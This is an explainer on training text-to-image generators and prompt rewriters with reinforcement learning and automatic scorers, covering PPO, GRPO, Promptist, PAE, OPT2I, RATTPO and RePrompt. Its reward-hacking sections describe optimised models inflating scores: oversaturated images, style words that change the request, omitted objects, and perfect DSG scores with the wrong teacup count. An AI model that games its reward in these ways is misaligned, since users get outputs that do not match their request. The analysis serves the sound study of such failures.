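# Reinforcement learning on text-to-image prompts and generators with caption-based feedback

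## How image generators are trained on automatic feedback

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Qwen-Image, is a neural network that turns a written prompt into an image. Developers first train it on a huge collection of captioned pictures, which teaches it to produce similar images. This training only indirectly teaches it to follow prompts closely or make pictures that people like. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues, describes a typical failure in which the image is technically plausible but does not match a complex description.

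Reinforcement learning can train a generator on such goals directly. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, and each output receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. One training run may need tens of thousands of rewards, so researchers usually compute them with another program instead of collecting them from people. In caption-based feedback, that program uses a captioner, a vision-language model (one that takes an image and text and produces text) that describes the image. The reward measures either how well the description fits the prompt or how much probability the captioner assigns to the prompt as a description of the image.

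### From prompt to reward

The process starts with a user's prompt, such as "six turtles". In some systems, a language model called a prompt rewriter expands the prompt into a longer text that the generator handles better. The generator makes an image from the text. A scorer, which can be any model or program, then gives the image a number that serves as the reward. Training can adjust the rewriter, the generator or both. The scorer is usually "frozen", meaning that training doesn't change its weights.

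Rewriting prompts alone can greatly improve a generator's results. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people whether images matched their prompts, once with plain prompts and once with expanded ones. Expanding the prompts raised the share of correct images from 73.1% to 95.3% for Flux.1-dev, but only from 92.4% to 94.8% for Qwen-Image.

When a rewriter changes the user's prompt before the image is generated, the scorer has to compare the image with the original prompt. If it used the rewritten prompt, a rewriter that turned "six turtles" into "a turtle" could get a high reward for an easy picture.

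### From noise to image

During its initial training, a diffusion generator learns to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to real pictures. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and takes a series of steps, often a few dozen, each of which gives a slightly cleaner image. At each step, it usually draws the next image at random from a normal distribution whose mean the network computes from the current image, the prompt and the step number. A flow generator also moves from noise to image in steps, but its network computes a velocity, the direction in which to push the whole image. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the rule as "next image = current image + (change in time) × velocity", repeated until the noise is gone. A standard flow generator uses no randomness after the initial noise. Reinforcement learning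 works by making some choices more probable than others, so training a flow generator with GRPO, a method explained below, requires adding randomness to the steps.

Most scorers judge only the finished image, because they were trained on clean pictures and a half-denoised one is mostly noise. A program can predict the final image from an intermediate one and score the prediction, but *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the prediction is often inaccurate at the early, noisy steps. The common solution is to give every step the final image's score. This is crude because different steps affect different parts of the result. Early steps set the layout, middle ones the style and late ones the detail of objects, according to *Rhetorical Text-to-Image Generation via Two-layer Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025).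 If a picture has two turtles too many but their shells are drawn well, the steps that set the number of turtles get the same score as the steps that drew the shells. *TDM-R1* (2026) describes the result as a bias in the rewards of the intermediate steps.

### What the training maximises

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal as an expected reward:

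J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the policy, c for a prompt drawn from the training prompts, x for an image that the generator makes from c, and r for the scorer. E is the average over the random choice of prompt and the randomness of generation. When the policy is a prompt rewriter, the average also runs over the rewritten texts. Training improves the average score over the training prompts, and the formula includes no other prompts.

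Some scorers are differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how each pixel affects the score and pass that information straight back to the generator's weights. A scorer that writes a caption in words and then compares texts offers no such path. Policy-gradient methods do without it, since they need only the number. They estimate the direction in which to change the weights as

average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A ]

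where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. For a rewriter an action is the next word or word fragment, and for a diffusion generator it can be a single denoising step, the view taken in DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues. The symbol ∇ log π stands for the change in weights that would make the action more probable. A is the advantage: how much better the output scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. The baseline is there because prompts differ in difficulty. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent for "six turtles" and poor for "a turtle", so the comparison is often with the average for the same prompt.

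### Keeping the steps small

The estimate is valid only near the policy that produced the samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that reusing one batch of samples for many updates often changes the policy so much that it gets worse. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

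min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function holds ρ between the two limits, for instance 0.8 and 1.2 when ε is 0.2. PPO uses it to limit the gain from a change in the right direction, but not the penalty for a change in the wrong one. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 and the update has already made it 1.5 times as probable. The formula counts this as 1.2, so raising the probability further does not increase the objective. If the advantage is −1 instead, the formula takes the minimum of −1.5 and −1.2, which is −1.5. The full penalty remains, and lowering the probability still improves the objective.

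Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robotics tasks and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Using neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, because training failed badly on one task.

Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still move a policy far from the starting model. The KL penalty discourages this by subtracting β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the objective, where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become, and it is zero if nothing has changed. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves less room for improvement. Liu and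 colleagues say that the penalty can be overly restrictive, and Black and colleagues cite evidence that it may amount in practice to stopping training early.

### GRPO, with an example

PPO normally needs a second network, the value model, to estimate the baseline. For language models this network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes training expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy produces several outputs for the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline:

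advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four images for "six turtles" receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.212. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the best image more likely and those that led to the worst less likely, while the two average images contribute nothing. The rest of the method resembles PPO, including the clipped ratio. The KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss, whereas language-model training with PPO usually subtracts it from the reward.

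Because of the division, rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce exactly the same four advantages, even though the images may be indistinguishable to a person and the gaps may be noise in the scorer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the causes of trouble in image generators, since it encourages overfitting to tiny differences in score. If all four rewards are equal, the generator learns nothing from the group, so it can't learn from a prompt it always gets wrong until one attempt scores above the others.

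GRPO computes its baseline from its samples, so it tends to use many of them. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that in GRPO generally, an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other outputs for the same prompt.

### Six ways to score eight turtles

The discussion so far has taken the reward as given, but whether the reward reflects an error in the image depends on the kind of scorer. If the prompt is "six turtles" and the generator makes a clear, attractive picture of eight, some kinds of scorer will lower the reward for the wrong count and others will not.

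Embedding similarity is the simplest check. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with texts, converts the image and the prompt into lists of numbers, and the score (CLIPScore) is the cosine of the angle between them. The picture is full of turtles, so the score is likely to be high however many there are. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) measured how often automatic verdicts agreed with human ones. On counting prompts, CLIPScore's agreement rate was 22 percentage points lower than that of their object-detection method, even after they tuned CLIPScore's pass mark for counting.

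Caption similarity scores an image by having a captioner describe it and a text-comparison program measure how close the description is to the prompt. Black and colleagues used the vision-language model LLaVA to write the description and BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to compare the texts. Suppose the prompt asks for a specific number of turtles on a beach. If the caption is "a group of turtles on a beach", the number is lost before the comparison begins. If the caption says "eight turtles" and the prompt gives a different number, the texts differ by one word, and the penalty for that word may be small. Black and colleagues caution that a small change in BERTScore can correspond to a large difference in relevance.

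Caption likelihood uses the same kind of model without having it write anything. The program inputs the image and the words "six turtles" and reads the probability that the captioner assigns to each word. If the image shows eight turtles, "turtles" should get a high probability and "six" a low one. This identifies the number as the error, provided that the captioner can count to eight and that its probabilities reflect the count.

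TIFA uses a language model to split the prompt into separate questions, such as "Are there turtles?" and "Are there six turtles?", which a vision-language model answers from the image. The eight-turtle picture would pass the first and fail the second. VQAScore puts the whole prompt into a single question and uses the probability of a "yes" as the score. On their own benchmark, Kamath and colleagues measured how likely each scorer was to rank a correct image above an incorrect one. TIFA reached 91.6% and VQAScore 92.4%, while Soft-TIFA, their own variant, which combines graded judgments on each part of the prompt, reached 94.5%. Better ranking is useful even without training. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (2024) found that picking the best of three to nine candidate images by VQAScore improved human ratings two to three times as much as picking by preference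 scorers such as PickScore.

An object detector draws a box around each turtle and a program counts the boxes. The count is eight rather than six, so the image fails. No other kind of scorer gives as definite an answer, and the boxes show why the image failed. But a detector can find only the types of object it was trained on, and it can merge overlapping animals into one box. The detector that Ghosh and colleagues use recognises the 80 object types in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and turtles are not among them.

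Other scorers predict which images people prefer. Researchers collect people's choices between images made for the same prompt and train a model to give the chosen image the higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer image A to image B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is a curve rising from 0 to 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that people choose A is 73%. HPS, PickScore and ImageReward are scorers of this type, and their output is a preference reward. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this single number mixes beauty, realism and agreement with the prompt. If the prompt asks for six turtles, an attractive image of eight may well score higher than a clumsy image of six, and people may in fact prefer it.

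Benchmarks use the same kinds of automatic scoring. GenEval, by Ghosh and colleagues, has 553 template prompts that cover single objects, pairs of objects, counts from two to four, colours, positions and pairs of coloured objects. It marks each image right or wrong using an object detector and a CLIP colour check. T2I-CompBench tests how well a generator combines objects, attributes and relations. The enlarged version by Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), *T2I-CompBench++*, has 8,000 prompts in eight categories, including counts up to eight, and uses scoring methods suited to the category. Either benchmark can also supply the reward during training, but a high score on a benchmark used this way is weak evidence of general improvement.

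### Reward hacking

Each scorer is a proxy, usually for a person's judgment of the image. Reward hacking means raising the score while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A scorer's mistakes become reward hacking only when training leads the generator to produce more of the images the scorer overrates.

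A generator can exploit flaws in its reward without intending to. Suppose all the images in a GRPO group show the wrong number of turtles, but one has slightly glossier shells and a preference scorer gives it an extra hundredth of a point. The advantage formula turns that hundredth into a strong push towards gloss. After thousands of updates, every image may be glossy, with the turtle count no more accurate than before. Wang and colleagues collect reported examples from image generators: oversaturated colours, artificial textures, grid patterns, duplicated objects, and gigantic lettering produced to satisfy a reward for legible text. The images also become less varied, because the objective on its own favours producing the highest-scoring image repeatedly.

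Reward can rise during training either because the images are improving or because the scorer is failing. Telling these apart requires a measure that was not used in training, such as human judgment or a different kind of scorer. A second scorer with the same weaknesses as the first would make the same mistakes.

### When conditions change

Gains can also disappear without reward hacking because of distribution shift, where the trained system is used in conditions that its training did not include. In the prompt-to-image pipeline, the prompts, the generator or the images can differ from those in training.

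Users word their requests differently from the training prompts. A system trained on "six turtles" may do worse on "half a dozen turtles", even though both ask for the same picture. This dependence on the wording of the training prompts is called prompt overfitting. Template benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting it because their wording varies little. Every GenEval prompt, for example, begins "a photo of". For colours, shapes and textures, Huang and colleagues reserve 100 of the 300 test prompts for adjective-noun combinations absent from their training set, which tests new content more than new phrasing.

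A rewriter learns which prompts work well with one generator, but another generator may respond to them differently or not process them in full. Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1-dev use a CLIP text encoder that cuts a prompt off after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Kamath and colleagues found that many rewritten prompts exceeded this limit. This probably did little harm in their case because the lost endings mostly concerned style, but if a prompt gave the number of turtles last, the cutoff would remove the user's main request.

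Finally, the images may be unlike those the scorer was trained on. GenEval's detector learned "dining table" from COCO photographs, which usually show tables from above with chairs or people around them. Kamath and colleagues show an image of a table, made by the 2025 generator Bagel, that fails because the detector labels the table a bench. They collected 23,226 human judgments on eight generators to see how common such errors had become. GenEval's score was within 2.4 percentage points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (75.4% against 93.1%). With rewritten prompts, the newest generators reached at least 94.8% by human judgment, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish them. *EPIC* (2026), a method for controlling image generation, ran into the same problem with GenEval's scoring. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227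 of its images that GenEval had failed and accepted 190, although that check relied on another automatic judge.

Those errors built up over years, as new generators appeared and the detector stayed the same. Reinforcement learning can cause the same kind of shift within a single run, because each update moves the images further from the data a frozen scorer was trained on. The resulting scores are likely to be too high, since training favours images that the scorer overrates. GenEval's detector erred in the other direction, giving low scores to good images that had not been optimised for it.

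## Promptist: training a language model to rewrite prompts

Stable Diffusion users in 2022 found that a plain description often produced a dull picture. Adding phrases such as "highly detailed" or "trending on artstation" (ArtStation is a website where artists show their work) made the picture look better, but finding the right phrases took trial and error. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a language model called Promptist to rewrite prompts this way automatically. Promptist began the line of work that trains prompt rewriters by reinforcement learning, using scores given to the resulting images.

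Promptist's results are now dated, as are those of the 2024 methods described below. It used a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to rewrite prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images. Some recent generators, such as Qwen-Image, already follow plain prompts well. But later rewriters such as RePrompt and SCOPE keep the same basic loop, with GRPO in place of PPO.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, GPT-2 was trained to imitate experienced users. Hao and colleagues collected 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a website that shows generated images with their prompts. Most of these prompts begin with the main content and end with modifiers, such as an art style or an artist's name. The researchers then made four plainer versions of each prompt to stand in for what a user might have written first. For a prompt about a "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail", one version kept only those words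 and another added back a random modifier. An OpenAI language model wrote the other two by rephrasing the main content and the full prompt as ordinary sentences. The researchers trained GPT-2 on the resulting 360,000 pairs to turn each plainer version into the original prompt. They chose a slightly undertrained version of the model to leave room for exploration in the next stage.

The second stage used PPO and needed only plain prompts, because a reward replaced the target rewrites. Hao and colleagues used 600,000 user prompts from DiffusionDB, 600,000 captions from COCO and 40,000 object labels from ImageNet. The policy rewrote each prompt, the frozen generator made three images from the new version, and two frozen scorers rated them. PPO then updated the policy using the average reward. The method needs only the generator's images, so it can also work with a generator whose weights are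 secret.

Very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures, especially when the original prompt was a single label, so the researchers capped each rewrite during training at a randomly chosen length between 15 and 75 tokens. The supervised stage took three hours on four V100 GPUs, and reinforcement learning took two and a half days on 32.

### The reward

Let x be the user's prompt and y the rewritten one. The reward is

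R = relevance + aesthetic gain − 0.2 × log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

relevance = min( 20 × CLIP(x, image from y) − 5.6, 0 )

aesthetic gain = aes(image from y) − aes(image from x)

CLIP(x, image from y) is the similarity between the new image and the original prompt. The function aes is an aesthetic predictor, a small model that estimates from CLIP's representation of an image how highly people would rate its looks. Its scores in these experiments mostly lie between 5 and 7. The last term is a KL penalty, where π is the policy and π_SFT is the model from the supervised stage.

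The relevance term reaches zero at a similarity of 0.28 and stays there at higher similarities. Below 0.28, each drop of 0.01 in similarity lowers the term by 0.2. Hao and colleagues chose these constants to fit the usual range of CLIP scores. They wanted the policy to work on an image's appearance once its subject was right. Without the cap, raising the similarity from 0.30 to 0.34 would add as much reward as a gain of 0.8 in the aesthetic score, so the policy could increase its reward by making the subject more and more obvious.

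Suppose the original prompt's image has an aesthetic score of 5.4, and the rewrite's image has a score of 6.2 and a similarity of 0.25. The aesthetic gain is 0.8 and the relevance term is 20 × 0.25 − 5.6 = −0.6. If the rewrite is twice as probable as it was after the supervised stage, the KL term subtracts 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14. The total is 0.06. With a similarity of either 0.28 or 0.35, the total would be 0.66, because the relevance term is capped at zero.

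The relevance term penalizes a loss of relevance, but a large enough aesthetic gain can offset the penalty. On DiffusionDB prompts, Promptist raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26, while the average similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Hao and colleagues regard 0.26 as relevant enough, although their formula subtracts 0.4 from the reward for an image at that level.

### What reinforcement learning added

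Hao and colleagues tested the model on 256 prompts of each kind. The table shows the gain in reward over the plain prompt after supervised training alone and then after reinforcement learning.

| Test prompts | Supervised only | With reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexica, main content | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Lexica, main content and some modifiers | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Lexica, main content rephrased | 0.44 | 0.63 |
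| Lexica, full prompt rephrased | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DiffusionDB | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| COCO captions | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Hao and colleagues call the COCO captions "out-of-domain" because the supervised stage contained none. But the second stage trained on 600,000 other COCO captions, so part of the large gain on COCO may come from training on the same kind of prompt. The rephrased Lexica prompts are better evidence of generalisation, because the second stage improved the results on them without using any Lexica prompts.

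Three people also judged which images from the different prompts were more pleasing. They generally preferred Promptist's images to those from the plain prompts, and its lead over human-engineered prompts was smaller. Because they were judging how pleasing the images were, their preferences are little evidence of whether the images still matched the request.

Adding the same tags to every prompt might have worked as well as Promptist. Hao and colleagues tried this with fixed sets of popular tags, such as "digital painting, intricate, fantasy". On COCO captions the best set scored −0.2, against 0.1 for Promptist. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, noticed that Promptist gave many different prompts nearly the same ending, so they attached its most frequent endings to new prompts. These endings scored higher than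 Promptist on COCO captions (0.75 against 0.65) and on short prompts written by ChatGPT (0.82 against 0.76), but lower on Lexica (0.72 against 0.76) and DiffusionDB (0.69 against 0.76). The test counted only the best of 16 rewrites per prompt, which disadvantages a model whose rewrites are nearly identical. Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning had found good endings but that fitting them to the individual prompt added little.

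### When style words change the request

In one published example, Promptist added terms including "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration" to the prompt "The roof is wet from the rain". The new picture still shows a wet roof, so its CLIP score should not fall much, but someone who wanted a photograph would get a painting. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the Lexica prompts are biased towards artwork over realistic photographs, since most of them name an artist.

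The reward can even encourage this change. *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how adding single phrases to Lexica prompts affected the images. Adding "digital painting" raised both the average aesthetic score, from 5.58 to 5.79, and the CLIP similarity, from 0.28 to 0.30. Adding "artstation" raised the aesthetic score more, to 5.83, but lowered the similarity to 0.26.

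Promptist does less well when judged by other scorers. Mo and colleagues found that on COCO captions it raised the aesthetic score, which it was trained to increase, from 5.37 to 6.15. But PickScore, which was not used in training, rated the new image at least as high as the original in only 53.4% of cases. This gap is consistent with reward hacking, although the PickScore figure was higher on Lexica prompts, at 68.4%.

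Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, used DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) to test whether the images matched the captions. Like TIFA, DSG scores images using questions, but it also links the questions, so that "Is the bike covered in snow?" can count only if there is a bike. Promptist lowered the DSG score by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator it was trained with.

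Sometimes Promptist's rewrite leaves out part of the request. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare 64 difficult prompts with their Promptist rewrites. The model judged that 15.6% of the rewrites removed or contradicted an object, character or part of the scene, and that 7.8% changed a number. For example, one rewrite omitted the garbage bag from a prompt describing a raccoon holding a cane and a garbage bag. The model was told not to count added style as a change unless it contradicted the prompt, so the painted roof probably would not have counted.

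### Adding weights and timing to words

Promptist chooses only which words to add. Mo and colleagues' method, Prompt Auto-Editing (PAE), also chooses how strongly each added word affects the image and during which denoising steps. Each action consists of a word, a time range and a weight. For example, [digital painting: 1→0: 0.75] applies the phrase from the start of denoising (1) to the end (0) at three-quarters strength. The policy can apply a word during the whole process, the first half or the second half, with a weight of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5. Each word therefore has 15 possible settings, but words in the same comma-separated phrase share one setting. To apply a weight, the program multiplies the numbers that represent the word in the generator's text encoder by that weight, then rescales the numbers for the whole prompt so that their average stays the same.

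PAE also has a supervised stage followed by PPO. For the first stage, Mo and colleagues split public prompts at the first comma and treated the rest as modifiers. They kept a prompt only if its modifiers raised the aesthetic score without lowering the CLIP score by more than a small tolerance. The reward in the second stage, before the KL penalty, is

min( CLIP − 0.28, 0 ) + min( PickScore − 18, 0 ) + α × ( aes(new image) − β × aes(original image) )

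They settled on α = 1 and β = 0. Their CLIP term has no factor of 20, so a fall in similarity from 0.28 to 0.26 lowers the reward by 0.02, compared with 0.4 in Promptist. The PickScore term partly makes up for this, because PickScore also takes the prompt into account.

The choice of β had a surprisingly large effect. With β = 0, the new image beat the original on PickScore in 58.0% of cases after 1,000 training episodes. With β = 1, as in Promptist, it did so in only 9.6%, and the aesthetic and CLIP scores were close to those of plain prompts, which suggests that the policy had learned to change very little. Subtracting the original image's score doesn't affect which rewrite is best for a prompt, so the difference must come from how training proceeded.

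PAE was only slightly better than Promptist. Its PickScore success rate was 73.9% against 68.4% on Lexica prompts and 53.8% against 53.4% on COCO captions, even though PAE had trained on PickScore and Promptist had not. The trained policy chose the second half of denoising more often than the first for most of its common style words, which fits the finding that late steps determine the details. Unlike Promptist, PAE has to change how the generator reads its prompt, so it can't work with a generator that accepts only text.

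### One reward and one generator

A rewriter trained this way learns what one scorer rewards in the images of one generator. Promptist's gains carried over to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the generator used in training. Yun and colleagues then tried three less similar generators, using short ChatGPT prompts and the original reward. The supervised model scored 0.53 on SSD-1B, 0.54 on SDXL-Turbo and 0.77 on Stable Diffusion 3, while Promptist scored 0.46, 0.47 and 0.73. These gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs, but reinforcement learning brought no visible benefit on any of the three.

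Promptist must be retrained for each new reward, and the old settings may not work. When Yun and colleagues retrained it on the preference scorer HPSv2, its reward was −0.05, compared with 0.01 for the supervised model. On ImageReward, it scored slightly higher than the supervised model, 0.70 against 0.66.

They blamed the narrow range of rewrites and proposed a method called PAG, which aims to produce each rewrite with a probability proportional to

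π_SFT(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

where r is the reward without its KL term and β is 0.05. A rewrite whose reward is 0.05 lower is then about 2.7 times less likely, other things being equal, but it doesn't disappear. In theory, the best policy under Promptist's KL penalty has the same form, with β = 0.2, which would make it less concentrated than PAG. The sameness of Promptist's rewrites therefore seems to come from how PPO trained the policy and not from the stated objective. A simple version of PAG collapsed too, until Yun and colleagues periodically reset part of the network and replayed successful prompts.

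PAG scored 0.95 on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with Promptist's 0.73. PAG's rewrites were varied but not always faithful to the original prompt. In Kim and colleagues' test on difficult prompts, it removed or contradicted something in the scene 37.5% of the time, more than twice as often as Promptist.

### Searching for a prompt without training

Mañas and colleagues' method, OPT2I, requires no training and searches for a better wording each time a user enters a prompt. The generator makes four images from the prompt, and a scorer rates how well they match the user's original wording. A large language model then receives the five best prompts so far with their scores and suggests five new ones. The cycle stops when a prompt gets a perfect score or after 30 rounds, which produce about 150 candidates. The language model also receives feedback on which parts of the request failed, such as a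 "no" to the question "Is the bike covered in snow?" It often then describes the missing item in more detail or moves it to the front of the prompt.

The researchers tested OPT2I on 185 difficult prompts from PartiPrompts. With Llama 2 as the language model and Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the generator, it raised the DSG score by 22.2 points. Generating 150 paraphrases without feedback and keeping the best raised it by 19.2 points, so most of the benefit came from making many attempts. Both figures may overstate the improvement, since the best of 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck. On ordinary COCO captions, OPT2I raised the score by 11.2 points and paraphrasing raised it by 10.7.

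The search took about 10 minutes for a COCO caption and 28 minutes for a difficult prompt on V100 processors. Mo and colleagues measured 0.69 seconds for Promptist to rewrite a prompt on a newer processor. If each search occupies one V100, the 80 GPU-days spent training Promptist would be enough for roughly 4,000 to 11,500 searches. For a service with many users and a fixed reward, training soon takes less compute than searching. Search makes more sense when there are few prompts or the reward keeps changing.

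### Searching for an unknown reward

OPT2I still depends on instructions written for its scorer. Kim and colleagues wanted a search method that could start with no information about the reward except the scores it returns. When they removed the reward description from a similar search method, that method needed about twice as many prompts to reach the same score.

RATTPO has the language model work out what raises the score during the search. In each round, the model receives up to 16 of the best and 16 of the worst prompts so far and proposes four hypotheses, such as that more detail about the lighting helps. It then writes two new prompts for each hypothesis, using the eight best prompts as examples. Twenty rounds give a budget of 160 prompts. The final DSG score fell from 0.650 to 0.639 when the hypotheses came from the best prompts alone, and to 0.622 when the model proposed one hypothesis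 per round instead of four.

Kim and colleagues tested four rewards. Besides ImageReward and DSG, they used LLMGrader, which has a multimodal language model give an overall mark out of 100, and ViPer, which predicts whether a particular person would like the image. In a 2026 revision, they used GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model and SDXL-Turbo as the generator. They also measured the final scores on new images not used in the search, so that lucky images from the search would not inflate the results.

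| Method and number of prompts tried | ImageReward | DSG | LLMGrader | ViPer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 0.813 | 0.475 | 86.0 | 0.497 |
| Promptist, 16 | 1.092 | 0.552 | 91.9 | 0.533 |
| OPT2I, searching for a high DSG score, 160 | 0.827 | 0.643 | 86.6 | 0.478 |
| Best paraphrase, 160 | 1.062 | 0.617 | 90.2 | 0.592 |
| Search with a handwritten reward description, 160 | 1.184 | 0.649 | 93.6 | not tested |
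| RATTPO, 80 | 1.156 | 0.639 | 92.9 | 0.658 |
| RATTPO, 160 | 1.191 | 0.650 | 93.6 | 0.694 |

RATTPO matched the search that was given a handwritten description. Its advantage over plain paraphrasing was largest for ViPer, where each person's taste is a different reward. The prompts it found for one person raised that person's predicted liking by 0.197 but other people's by only 0.021, so most of the gain was specific to that person.

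With 16 attempts, Promptist beat the best of 160 paraphrases on ImageReward and LLMGrader, both of which give higher scores to attractive images. It did worse on DSG and ViPer, which are further from the reward it trained on. Its DSG score here is higher than that of the original prompts, unlike in the test by Mañas and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues used the metric being tested to pick the best of its 16 rewrites, which is itself a small search.

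### Reward hacking without training

Search is also vulnerable to reward hacking, because it picks whatever the scorer rates highest. When Mañas and colleagues optimised the prompt "four teacups surrounding a kettle", every optimised version received a perfect DSG score, but the images still had the wrong number of cups. OPT2I stops at a perfect score, so it did not search further. The researchers warn that using such a scorer as a target may make its failures worse, by finding adversarial prompts that score well.

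Keeping the best of 160 independent paraphrases can make a wording at most 160 times as likely as it was before selection. Training has no such limit, since thousands of updates can make a once-rare phrase almost certain. OPT2I and RATTPO can go further than simple selection because each round builds on the last, but they start over with each new user prompt. Wording that fools the scorer on one prompt therefore isn't carried over to the next, whereas Promptist learned to reuse certain endings across prompts.

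To check how much of RATTPO's improvement depended on the scorer, Kim and colleagues kept DSG's questions but had a different vision-language model answer them. The gain over the original prompts fell from 0.175 to 0.131, about three-quarters of its original size. This check could not detect faults in the questions themselves.

They also applied their test for changed meaning to RATTPO and found no changes. One of the prompts tested was "A car drives on a road", which RATTPO turned into a classic cream-coloured car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees, lavender fields and distant villages. These details don't contradict the original, and ImageReward scored the result well above the plain version, but the user hadn't asked for them.

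## RePrompt and SCOPE: newer prompt rewriters for a frozen generator

Promptist learned to add style words that raise an aesthetic score, but these help little with a prompt like "a photo of a couch below a vase", where the hard part is putting the objects in the right places. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RePrompt* that FLUX.1-dev, an open generator released in 2024, got only 18% of GenEval's position prompts right. Their rewriter, also called RePrompt, writes a plan of the scene before it writes the prompt. SCOPE, a method from October 2026, changes how training divides the credit for an image among the words of the prompt. Both use GRPO and leave the generator frozen.

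### Planning the scene first

RePrompt is a version of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. It writes out reasoning about the scene and then a new prompt, and only the prompt goes to the generator. For the couch and the vase, the reasoning suggests putting the vase on a shelf or a floating counter. The prompt then describes a living room with a couch against the wall and a ceramic vase on a floating shelf above it. The user didn't ask for a shelf, but adding one gives the generator a physically plausible way to put the vase above the couch.

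The reward has three parts:

R = visual score + structure + length

visual score = 0.5 × ImageReward + 0.5 × VLM score

The VLM score comes from GPT-4V, a vision-language model that rates how well the image matches the request and how good it looks. The structure term is +1 if the output has the required format of reasoning followed by a prompt, and −1 otherwise. The length term is +1 if the new prompt has between 15 and 77 tokens, and −1 otherwise. The upper limit is also where a CLIP text encoder cuts a prompt off. Wu and colleagues scale the parts to the same variance before adding them.

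The two visual scorers can disagree. In one example, the prompt asks for a hot dog and a suitcase, and the image contains both, but the suitcase is far too small. GPT-4V gives it 0.7 because both objects are there, while ImageReward gives it 0.3, so the visual score is 0.5. The structure and length terms matter mainly at the start of training. Once all outputs in a GRPO group have the right format and length, these terms are equal across the group and cancel out of the advantages.

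Wu and colleagues built training prompts by filling six GenEval-style templates with 288 everyday objects listed by GPT-4, then removed any overlap with GenEval's test prompts. They used 8,000 prompts for supervised training and 1,000 for GRPO, with four outputs per prompt and FLUX.1-dev as the generator. The whole process took about six hours on eight A100 GPUs.

### Where RePrompt's gains came from

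Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added Promptist, PAG and newer OpenAI models to the comparison in an expanded version of *RePrompt*. The table shows GenEval scores for FLUX.1-dev with prompts from different rewriters.

| Rewriter | Counting | Position | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Promptist | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| PAG | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-3B without training | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
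| GPT-5 without training | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| RePrompt | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

About two-thirds of RePrompt's overall gain comes from position prompts. RePrompt improved counting slightly, while every other rewriter in the table made it worse, perhaps because extra description gives the generator more to draw. A trained model with 3 billion parameters also beat GPT-5, which had no feedback from FLUX.1-dev's images.

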